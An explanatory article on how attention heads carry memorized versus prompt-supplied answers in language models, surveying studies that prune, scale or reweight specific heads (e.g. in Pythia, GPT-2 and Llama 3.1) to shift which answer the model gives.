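# Pruning, scaling and reweighting attention heads so that language models follow supplied documents

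## How attention heads carry memorized and supplied answers to the output

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A prompt can also state facts, and these can contradict the ones in the weights. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", a model that has memorized France's capital may answer "Paris", or it may copy "Rome" from the prompt.

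The memory answer, here "Paris", is the one the model gives from its training when the prompt contains no document. The context answer, here "Rome", is the one stated by the document or sentence in the prompt. A prompt in which the two differ is called a knowledge conflict. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to resolve such conflicts inside the model by changing its attention heads, the many small parallel units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. They look for the heads that carry each answer, then switch them off, scale them or change what they attend to, so that the model follows the document.

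In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then put a false answer in the prompt, such as Rome for the capital of France. A reply of "Rome" therefore almost certainly came from the prompt. In practice, the document is more often right and the memory out of date. Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and pasting the best matches into the prompt, because documents can be updated after the model's training ends. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and went back to Astana in 2022. A model trained on text from the years between has "Nur-Sultan" as its memory answer, and if it repeats that name with a current encyclopedia page in the prompt, the search hasn't helped. An operator can also want the model to favor its memory over the prompt. In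 *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) mention prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the input and the memory answer is safer.

### The running sum inside a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a stored code for the token, and each layer adds to it, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

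Each layer adds to the tokens' vectors in two ways. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately, while its attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so "Rome", the sixth word, can affect the prediction only if heads carry information from it to that position, in one step or several.

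For each token up to the current one, a head computes a value vector, which is the content it can copy from that token. Separately it computes an attention weight for each of those tokens, a number between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions and passes the mixture through a matrix of its own. Writing a for the attention weights, v for the value vectors and O for the matrix:

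head output = O (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ)

The head then adds its output to the running sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a layer's stacked heads by one large matrix, as textbooks usually present it, is the same arithmetic as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding each result independently. We can therefore talk about the contribution of a single head.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, giving each token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, with a term for each head and each MLP, except that a normalization step rescales the vector just before the comparison.

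### Where "Paris" and "Rome" enter the sum

Jin and colleagues traced the two answers through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1,200 heads. They first zeroed the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Removing MLPs hurt the prediction in the early layers but hardly at all in the late ones, while attention blocks mattered at the last token in the middle and late layers. They then cut the attention from the last token to particular words. The last token first received the relation asked about ("capital of"), then the country in the question, and later information from the false sentence, which gave Rome as the capital of France. On prompts where the model answered "Paris", cutting attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and cutting attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. So the country name contributes to the memorized answer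 and the false city to the supplied one, in roughly the same layers.

The route depends on the prompt, though. When the prompt contained a true sentence alongside the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and it now copied "Paris" from the text instead of drawing it from the country name. A head that matters for "Paris" on one prompt may therefore be inactive on another with the same answer.

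Heads and MLPs both contribute to recall. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts of the form "The capital of France is", with no conflicting sentence, mostly in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads). The two heads that mattered most for the right answer chiefly carried the word "France" to the last position, and a later MLP then pushed the sum from "France" towards "Paris". One of these heads, in layer 9, could also map countries to capitals by itself. The other, in layer 10, could not, so a head can contribute to the right answer without producing it. These results are somewhat at odds with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that the output of late attention blocks pointed to the final answer far more often than the output of MLPs did. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a conflicting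 sentence gives the heads a city to copy, which may explain most of the difference.

### Three places to intervene, and a worked sum

The formula for the head output allows three interventions. Pruning, also called ablation or knockout, sets the whole head output to zero. Scaling multiplies the head output by a factor α. Yu and colleagues scale the value vectors instead, which has the same effect because the output is proportional to them. With α = 1 nothing changes, α = 0 is pruning, and a negative α reverses the head's effect, so a head that promoted an answer now suppresses it. The third and narrowest intervention multiplies only the attention weight on one token by α and leaves the rest of the head alone. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) makes this kind of edit to a small number of attention entries. All three interventions happen while the model runs and leave its stored weights unchanged,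 so an operator can switch them on for one prompt and off for the next.

As a toy example, suppose a "Paris head" adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris", a "Rome head" adds 1.5 to the logit of "Rome", and the rest of the model contributes equally to both logits. Between these two answers, the probability of "Rome" is then e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^2.0), or 38%.

| Intervention | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Rome" | Share of "Rome" |
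|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Paris head halved (α = 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Paris head pruned (α = 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Rome head doubled (α = 2) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 73% |

Only the gap between the two logits matters, so pruning the Paris head, which changes the gap by 2.0, has a larger effect than doubling the Rome head, which changes it by 1.5.

For the single attention weight, the Rome head's 1.5 needs a further breakdown. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so its push on a logit splits by source token too, a decomposition that *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses. If 1.2 of the 1.5 comes from the word "Rome" and 0.3 from the other words, doubling the weight on "Rome" alone raises the head's push to 2.7 and the share of "Rome" to 67%. That is a bit less than doubling the whole head, and whatever the head takes from the other words stays the same. (This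 assumes that the multiplication comes after the weights have been made to add up to 1, so that afterwards they no longer do.)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that effects add up in logits, not percentages, so a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. In the toy example, subtracting 1.0 from the "Paris" logit raises "Rome" by 24 points the first time and by 20 the second. If the Paris head had started at 6.0, the same subtraction would have raised "Rome" only from 1.1% to 2.9%. An intervention that flips most answers in one model and few in another may therefore be changing the logits by the same amount in both.

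The toy sum leaves out the later layers. In a real network, a head in a middle layer also feeds every layer after it, so pruning the head changes what those layers add. The head's direct effect is the part that goes straight into the final sum, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through later components.

### How researchers find the heads

The method that needs the least compute is logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output raises or lowers the logit of a given token. Yu and colleagues take a head's vector at the last position, multiply it by that head's slice of the output matrix, and compare the result with the vocabulary vectors of the two candidate cities. This gives a number for each city, and the difference between the two shows which city the head promotes more and by how much. One run of the model is enough to score every head on a prompt, which in Pythia-1.4B,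 a small research model, means 384 heads. In the toy sum, the method would return 2.0 and 1.5.

But direct logit attribution captures only a head's direct effect on the output. The head that Lv and colleagues found in layer 10, which carries the word "France" forward for an MLP to work on, could score close to zero for "Paris" and still be essential. The method can also make a head look influential when later heads have erased its contribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Yu and colleagues also found that a head's role shifted from one batch of prompts to the next, and they kept the heads that pushed consistently in one direction. An average can otherwise hide the fact that a head supports both answers.

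Gradient scores take the indirect effects into account. A gradient is the rate at which the model's final score changes when one internal number changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network delivers it for every head at once. Jin and colleagues multiply each head's output by its gradient, compute this once with the memory answer as the target and once with the context answer, and subtract. A close relative, attribution patching, uses the gradient to predict what would happen if a head's activation (the vector it produces) took the value it has on some other prompt:

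estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) · gradient

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that attribution patching needs two forward runs and one backward run to estimate the effects of all components. They also describe two ways the method can miss an important component. An attention weight already close to 1 barely responds to a small change in its inputs, so the gradient is near zero even where replacing those inputs entirely would change the weight a lot. And when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small.

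*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares gradient estimates with the effects of true replacements in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On a GPT-2 task about which of two named people receives an object, a head in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate. The paper traces most of the error to the layers after the component, where the response is nonlinear and a linear estimate misses the curvature. The errors were largest on factual prompts, the kind relevant to "Paris" and "Rome". For the five components with the largest true effect, the average error was 42% to 69% of the full range of effects in the five models tested on facts, against 7% to 44% on the other tasks. The proposed correction, which adds a second-order term, worked well on other tasks but took only 4 to 11 points off the factual errors. The factual test replaces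 one word with a random token, a cruder change than swapping one capital for another, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. Still, a ranking of memory heads based on gradients alone may be unreliable.

Activation patching makes the replacement instead of estimating its effect. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The first run stores the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in", the second processes "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and the third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one stored activation in place of its own. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference between the prompts. For the France prompt, one could store a head's output from a version that says "Madrid" where the original says "Rome", insert it into the original run, and measure how far the support for "Rome" falls. This takes a separate run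 for every head and every pair of prompts, or 1,200 runs per pair in GPT-2 XL, so Kramár and colleagues use the gradient estimate to choose candidates and patch only the top ones.

Which heads patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Changing "Rome" to "Madrid" picks out heads that carry the supplied city, and changing "France" to "Poland" throughout picks out heads that handle the country. Neither change reveals a head that responds only to the question format. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching. Inserting activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting original activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply an answer alone, replacing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the necessity test misses both.

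Such redundancy is common. Backup heads, as they are called, do little until another head fails, and then take over part of its job. In the measurements that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation was about 0.7 of the lost effect. If we prune the Paris head in the toy sum and a backup restores 0.7 of its 2.0, "Paris" still has 1.4 against 1.5 for "Rome". The share of "Rome" is then 52%, rather than the 82% given by simple subtraction.

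Some heads consistently lower the score of the correct answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it an unsolved problem how to count them when judging whether an analysis is complete. They also warn that the usual measure, the difference between two logits, can change because one logit rose or because the other fell. An edit that merely damages the model pulls all its predictions closer together, so on a knowledge conflict where the model strongly favours "Paris" over "Rome", general damage would look like a shift towards "Rome". They recommend checking the two logits separately. They also caution against pruning by setting activations to zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation and can put the network in a state that no real prompt produces.

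Path patching measures an attention head's effect on the output without the help of any later head. In the version set out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher records every head's activation on the original prompt and on an altered one, then reruns the original with one head's activation taken from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. The MLPs and normalization steps recompute as usual. The change in the output is the head's effect, which backup heads cannot mask because they are frozen. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way of stating and testing claims about which parts of a network matter. Jin and colleagues switched from gradient scores to path patching because a gradient mixes a head's own influence with that of other heads, and they based their pruning method on the resulting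 ranking.

Because of this freezing, a head that affects the output only through later heads scores zero on the direct route to the output. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching alone identifies only which heads are important. A high score does not show whether the head stores facts about capitals, copies any city in the prompt, or does something else that helps.

### Methods that need no access to the heads

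The obvious alternative is to instruct the model in the prompt to answer from the supplied text, even where that text contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. This adds a few tokens to the input and works with any model that accepts text.

Contrastive decoding adjusts the next-token scores. The software runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference between the two sets of scores, so tokens that the document made more likely gain further. The best-known version for this purpose is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the toy sum, removing the false sentence leaves the Rome head nothing to copy, so the score for "Rome" drops from 1.5 to 0 while "Paris" stays at 2.0. Adding that difference of 1.5 to its score with the document gives "Rome" 3.0 and a share of 73%, the same as doubling the Rome head.

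Prompt instructions and context-aware decoding (CAD) are both serious competitors. Jin and colleagues tested them on LLaMA2-7B and measured the context usage rate, the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the context answer. When one short sentence stated the false capital, the rate was 53.7% untreated, 96.6% with an instruction and 95.5% with CAD. After they had another model rewrite the sentence as a longer document, the rate was 4.0% untreated, 2.2% with the instruction and 70.6% with CAD. Instructions are evidently unreliable when the supplied text looks most like a real document. CAD holds up better but needs a second run of the model for every token, and, as Jin and colleagues note, it cannot directly strengthen the memory answer for someone who wants that instead.

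Editing a head requires access to the model's weights and the ability to change its computation while it runs. Outsiders cannot do this with a model offered only through an interface that returns text, or text with token probabilities. Yu and colleagues worked on Pythia and GPT-2, and Jin and colleagues on those two families plus GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA 2. Anyone can download the weights of all these models.

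## Scaling a single head in Pythia-1.4B, 2023

Yu and colleagues at Brown University introduced the terms "memory head" and "in-context head", which later papers shortened to "context head", in a study presented in December 2023. The study mostly concerns Pythia-1.4B, whose training text is public. Multiplying the output of a single head by a negative number raised the share of conflict prompts on which the model gave the context answer from 26% to 86%.

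The data consist of 248 countries and territories with their capitals, plus six alternative names. Yu and colleagues paired every country with the capitals of all the others. Each of the 62,992 prompts states a false capital in one sentence and then asks for the capital, as in the France example. All of them are therefore substitution conflicts (conflicts made by swapping the answer in one short sentence). The model replies with a full sentence, which counts as a context answer if it contains the false city and as a memory answer if it contains the true capital.

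According to Yu and colleagues, the models named one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, depending on their size. But their figures for Pythia-1.4B on the full set, 26% context answers and 43% memory answers, add up to only 69%, so the model named neither city on the other 31% of prompts.

### Frequent facts resist the prompt

Before looking inside the model, Yu and colleagues asked which facts a false sentence can override. They counted how many of the 210 million documents in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, mention each country, each capital, and each country together with its own capital. Then they sorted the prompts into ten bins from rarest to most frequent.

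The more training documents mention a country, the more often the model gives the memory answer. The model is also more likely to repeat a false capital from the context if it is a rare one such as Palikir than a famous one such as Beijing. One possible reason is that training on many documents about Beijing also links it strongly to China. Consistent with this, context answers became rarer as the false city appeared more often alongside its own country in the training data. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave more memory answers, starting with the most frequent countries and extending to rarer ones as the models grew.

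In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated this part of the study on 31 models, without the head scaling, and estimated frequency from a general word-frequency list instead of the Pile. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of memory answers rose from 10.8% for the rarest tenth of countries to 67.1% for the most common tenth. The pattern held clearly in 17 of the 31 models but did not appear in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which are much newer than Pythia.

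Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals firmly, or that the study's word list may not match the Qwen models' training text. Qwen3-14B also gave the memory answer on fewer than 3% of prompts in every frequency bin, which left almost no variation to explain. It did know the capitals, since its share of memory answers rose to 95% when the opening "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question.

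*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) supports the frequency effect with 122 kinds of question instead of one. It measures how much a sentence in the prompt changes the model's uncertainty about the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the change was smaller for names that appear near their answers more often in the Pile, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. The change was rarely large for very familiar names, but it could be large or small for unfamiliar ones. Frequency therefore limits how large the change can be, but leaves much of the variation below that limit unexplained.

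### How the search arrived at heads 15.7 and 19.14

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues drew 200 prompts. From each frequency bin they took ten prompts where the model had given the memory answer and ten where it had given the context answer. They ran these through the model in batches of five and scored every head by logit attribution.

Over 20 randomly chosen prompts, the strongest contribution from a single head was about 4 logits towards the context answer and about 10 towards the memory answer. Strong memory heads were more common than strong context heads, and their locations changed from prompt to prompt. Yu and colleagues therefore used attribution only to make a shortlist, then scaled each head on it and kept the one that changed the most answers in the intended direction. They chose 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15) as the memory head and 19.14 as the context head.

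The choice of heads is somewhat uncertain. With a different sample of prompts, the search identified head 11.11 as a memory head, and scaling it had a similar effect. The paper also labels the context head inconsistently, as 19.14 in the main results and most captions, 19.12 in an appendix table, and 19.4 in the analysis of the head's weights.

### Choosing the factor

The intervention multiplies the chosen head's value vectors by α. The head's attention weights stay the same, so it still draws on the same words in the same proportions. The change in its output affects every later layer.

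Yu and colleagues chose α by trying a range of values on the 200 prompts. On the 100 memory-answer prompts, they looked for the value that turned the most replies into context answers, by scaling either the memory head down or the context head up. On the 100 context-answer prompts, they did the reverse.

The most successful setting was α = −0.7 on head 15.7, which flipped 86% of the memory answers to the context answer. After the intervention, the model no longer gave the memory answer on any of these prompts. The exact factor is uncertain because captions in the appendix list −1.5 for head 15.7 and −0.7 for the alternative head 11.11.

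Counting flipped answers doesn't measure what else the factor might change. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) later used the same kind of capital prompt and trained the scaling factors to switch the answer in both directions, with penalties for changing the probabilities of unrelated words and for intervening in many places. Scaling flipped answers about as well as adding a trained vector to the model's activations, and it needed far fewer adjustments.

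### Why a negative factor goes further than pruning

Pruning a memory head leaves intact any support for the memory answer from elsewhere in the network, while reversing the head can also cancel some of that support. Stoehr and colleagues note that scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse a direction the model already encodes, but cannot introduce a new one.

A small change to the toy sum from the France example shows the difference. Suppose that the MLPs add another 2.0 to "Paris", on top of the 2.0 from the Paris head:

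| α on the Paris head | Head's push on "Paris" | Total for "Paris" | Total for "Rome" | Share of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 0 (pruned) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| −0.7 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 71% |

Pruning the head leaves "Paris" ahead, while scaling it by the negative factor puts "Rome" ahead. The head's direct contribution changes by (1 − α) times its normal size, so α = −0.7 has 1.7 times the effect of pruning. A flipped answer is therefore weaker evidence about where the memory comes from. In the table, reversing the head flips the answer even though half of the memory is stored in the MLPs, so an 86% flip rate doesn't show that head 15.7 is the only source of the capital, or even the main one. Yu and colleagues also note that the head may have other functions and that other heads may share this one.

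Reversing a head lowers the score of every word it would normally raise. To find these words, Yu and colleagues multiplied the head's value and output matrices to get a fixed map from what the head reads to what it writes. They split this map into directions, ordered by strength, and looked up the vocabulary words closest to each. For head 15.7, one direction gave "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", another gave "Greek" and "Athens", and a third gave "Japan", "Singapore" and "Tokyo". The context head showed no such clusters. They concluded that head 15.7 promotes words about places and doesn't represent anything as general as truthfulness. Head 11.11 had no readable theme either, although scaling it worked about as well.

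### Results on all 62,992 prompts

Yu and colleagues then applied the chosen heads and factors to the full set of prompts. With head 15.7 reversed, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract) and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. The 200 tuning prompts are included but make up only 0.3% of the full set. A more important limitation is that every test prompt uses the same two sentences as the tuning prompts, so the result shows that the factor carries over to new pairs of country and city, but not whether it carries over to new wording.

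The other three interventions did much less. Scaling up the context head added about 12 points to the context answers and took about 20 points off the memory answers, so more replies named neither city. Increasing the memory answers was hardest, and scaling up head 15.7 raised them only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads alone may not be enough to strengthen the memory answer, because earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLPs.

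Reversing head 15.7 also removed the frequency effect. Memory answers were about equally rare for well-known and obscure countries, and context answers were about equally common. Some of this flattening is unavoidable, since memory answers had fallen to 4% on average and had little room to vary. Scaling up the context head instead left the frequency effect in place, and the model still resisted false capitals that were famous cities.

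Scaling the head seems to affect the wording of the replies as well as the choice between the two cities. For a prompt that gives Tirana as the capital of Antigua and Barbuda, the unmodified model wrote "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". With head 15.7 reversed, it wrote that the capital is Tirana, in the same words as the prompt. The intervention raised the number of replies beginning "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, or 91% of all replies, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the context answer.

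Part of the gain comes from getting the model to answer in a form that lets it copy the prompt. Context answers rose by 60 points while memory answers fell by only 39, so a net 21 points came from prompts where the model had previously named neither city. Most of those replies had just repeated the country's name. Yu and colleagues suggest that lowering the memory head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they do not test this.

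The study doesn't compare the intervention with simple changes to the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues later found that stating the false capital twice instead of once brought every Pythia model they tested to between 85% and 97% context answers. Pythia-1.4B started at 47%. They scored the models by which of the two cities was more probable, which excludes any third answer, so their percentages are higher than a count of written replies would give. Still, on these prompts, repeating one sentence seems to have about the same effect as reversing head 15.7, and it needs no access to the model's weights.

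### Other models and other facts

Yu and colleagues ran the same search on two other models and report that each has a single head that mainly controls the use of memorized capitals. These were head 17.17 in Pythia-2.8B, scaled by −2.8, and head 35.19 in GPT-2 XL, scaled by −6.8. A factor of −6.8 shifts the sum by 7.8 times the head's normal contribution, compared with 1.7 times for −0.7. The head in GPT-2 XL may have needed a larger factor because it normally contributes less, or because more of the memorized answer comes from other components.

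The intervention raised the share of context answers by 60 points on capitals, but it failed on other kinds of facts. The researchers applied the same heads and factors, without further tuning, to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields. A typical prompt contains the false claim that Google developed Apple's A5 chip, followed by a slightly reworded question about who created it. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly without the false claim. On these prompts, the intervention lowered the shares of both context answers and memory answers, and the model more often gave an answer that was neither.

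Yu and colleagues blame the specialization of head 15.7, since CounterFact also covers names, dates and other things that have little to do with places. That explanation fits the head's vocabulary, but the test changed both the wording and the subject. The new prompts end in an unfinished sentence instead of a question, which leaves less room for the shift towards restating the question that had a large effect on capitals. Judging by the Qwen3-14B result, wording alone can change the balance considerably.

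This early study used small models and one template, and Yu and colleagues caution against general claims about what a given head does. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) later questioned how far a single head can generalize, reporting in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that heads can change role when a whole paragraph, rather than one sentence, supports the false answer. Jin and colleagues, however, found that the larger groups of heads they identified on questions about capitals also worked on questions about languages, countries and continents.

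## Changing how strongly heads attend to the supplied answer, 2024 and 2025

Yu and colleagues scaled a head's entire output, and scaling up a memory head barely raised the share of memory answers. *Competition of Mechanisms*, a 2024 study by Francesco Ortu and colleagues, instead changed only the attention from the last token to the supplied answer, multiplying it by 5 in two heads of GPT-2 small. The share of conflict prompts on which the model preferred the memory answer rose from 4% to about 50%, so the edit moves the model away from the text in its prompt. Making answers follow a document requires the opposite change, which means lowering the factor in these heads or raising it in heads that copy.

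### Prompts that redefine a fact

Each prompt states a false claim after the word "Redefine" and then repeats the sentence without its ending, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In this example, the context answer is "Google" and the memory answer is "Apple". The claims come from CounterFact, the dataset on which the edit to head 15.7 had failed. Ortu's group drew 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. The group said it used only facts that the model completes correctly without the false claim, and only answers that are one token long.

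GPT-2 small favoured the supplied answer on 96% of the prompts and Pythia-6.9B on about 70%. The memory answer was more common when the two answers were close in meaning, measured by the similarity of their word vectors. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the memory answer almost 45% of the time.

The researchers then used logit attribution to see which heads decided the outcome. In GPT-2 small, heads L9H6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 pushed hardest towards the supplied answer. Two heads in the last two layers, L10H7 and L11H10, pushed strongly towards the memory answer, accounting for 33% and 37% respectively of the whole network's push in that direction. Removing both cut the memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

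All the influential heads attended mainly to "Google", even the memory heads, which one would expect to attend to "iPhone". L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the score of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 logits on average, more than any other head did. They added less to the score of "Apple" than the average head in their layers, so they favored "Apple" by suppressing "Google". Heads with the same attention pattern can therefore favor either answer, depending on what they output after attending to the token.

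### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already described L10H7 on ordinary web text, where no sentence contradicts the model's memory. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" in the text, and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

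They first tested the idea on the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when they made the head attend only to that token, it was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. The head's attention also depended on what the model was about to predict. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model was about to predict a token, the head attended to that token more than to any other.

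They then deleted everything the head does apart from these two behaviours. To see how much of the head remained, they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) / (divergence with the head removed)

McDougall and colleagues "removed" the head by replacing its direct effect with its average value. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of what L10H7 does on web text. The remaining quarter is unexplained, and they do not claim to predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

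On a "Redefine" prompt, the earlier heads copy "Google" into the running sum, and L10H7 pushes it down as it would "love". This does not require any information about who developed the iPhone. On ordinary text, the same behavior is useful because it stops the model from repeating words too confidently. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to slightly underconfident. L11H10 also pushes words down in this way, and it partly compensates when L10H7 is removed, since the words that L10H7 would have pushed down are still there for L11H10 to react to. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in the Pythia models.

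### Multiplying a few attention weights by five

Ortu's group multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the supplied answer in heads L10H7 and L11H10 of GPT-2 small, and in L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 of Pythia-6.9B. They did this after the softmax and did not rescale the other weights. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 produced the most answers from memory in both models. The share of these answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 small and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia-6.9B. The edit changes only two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 small computes for a prompt, and three of 270,848 in Pythia-6.9B.

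A toy example shows why such a small edit can flip an answer, and when it can't. Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15, "Apple" 12 and "the" 11.5, and a suppressing head contributes −1 to "Google" by attending to that word. Multiplying the attention by 5 changes the contribution to −5, so "Google" falls to 11 and "Apple" now has the highest logit. On another prompt, where the model recalls the fact less firmly and "Apple" has a logit of only 10, the same edit makes the model output "the". The edit only lowers "Google", so the model outputs whichever word came second.

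In the real network the two heads also interact. If L10H7 pushes "Google" down harder, L11H10 has a weaker prediction to react to, so the two effects don't simply add up.

### The filter, and the result on Llama 3.1 8B

Two University of Amsterdam teams that shared a co-author re-examined these results in 2025. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the stated condition that the model's top prediction is the true answer when the false claim is absent, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. On nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, the "memory answer" was not the answer the model gives from memory, so there was no knowledge conflict to resolve.

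Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with the filter applied, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small. The same edit raised the memory answer from 5% to 46% of the prompts on which the model gave one of the two answers. This is close to the original result, so the faulty filter doesn't explain it. They also confirmed that a few late heads dominate in GPT-2 small and that these heads attend to the supplied answer whichever side they support. (They call the edit an "ablation" even though the factor is 5.)

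Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the same size as Pythia-6.9B, behaved differently. Logit attribution showed one strong context head, L27H20, while many heads each contributed a little to the memory answer. The researchers zeroed L27H20, and separately boosted the two strongest memory heads, L28H15 and L31H14, first by a factor of 5 and then by 50. They report that zeroing L27H20 and boosting the pair by 5 were both only mildly effective, raising memory answers from 15% to 22%.

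They suggest that Llama may divide the work among more heads, or that logit attribution may fail to find the heads that matter. They could not explain why about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in Llama's last layer, a result that gives some weight to the second explanation. Path patching, which also counts a head's effects through later MLPs, might have found better targets.

### Changing the wording and the subject

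The repeated sentence in a "Redefine" prompt seems to encourage the model to copy. To test this, Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They also kept the original form and replaced "Redefine" with other opening words. The results below are for GPT-2 small, with both heads at a factor of 5. The percentages exclude replies that match neither answer.

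| Opening or form | Memory answers before | Memory answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Redefine, then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Rewording the prompt as a question had about as much effect as editing the heads. The opening word mattered less, but still changed the result of the edit by up to 19 points. "Fact Check" and "Review" made GPT-2 small more likely to repeat the false claim, possibly because articles that open with those words tend to follow them with true statements.

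The 94% in the last row is misleading because the edit also produced many replies that were neither the context answer nor the memory answer. Across 4,329 question prompts, the edit cut context answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised memory answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the other 1,403 prompts, the model gave some third word. This is the second case in the toy sum, where lowering "Google" doesn't raise "Apple".

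Dotsinski and colleagues also sorted the 10,000 original GPT-2 prompts by subject with an automatic classifier. Over half were about cars or computers. After the edit, GPT-2 small gave the memory answer more often than the supplied one in only three categories: "Autos and Vehicles", "Computers and Electronics" and "Internet and Telecom". In every other category, including arts and entertainment and law and government, it still mostly gave the supplied answer.

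The product names seem to explain this. Questions about cars and computers nearly all ask which company makes a product, and the name often begins with the company, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so GPT-2 small can find the true answer in the prompt without recalling anything. Questions about an actor's citizenship contain no such clue.

The researchers repeated the test on MQuAKE, a dataset with more questions on entertainment, sports and government. The edit raised memory answers from two to eight in the nine prompts on computers and electronics, but it changed little in most categories. In "People and Society", context answers became more common. Only 228 prompts passed the filter, so these results are tentative.

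### Do the heads recall facts or suppress copying?

The second Amsterdam team, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), asked in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* how L10H7, L11H10 and the three Pythia heads raise the memory answer. The heads might suppress statements that the model takes to be false, or they might suppress copying in general, as McDougall and colleagues had found for L10H7. Both hypotheses make the same prediction when the prompt contains a false claim, so the team replaced the false claims with true ones. The prompt became, in effect, "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

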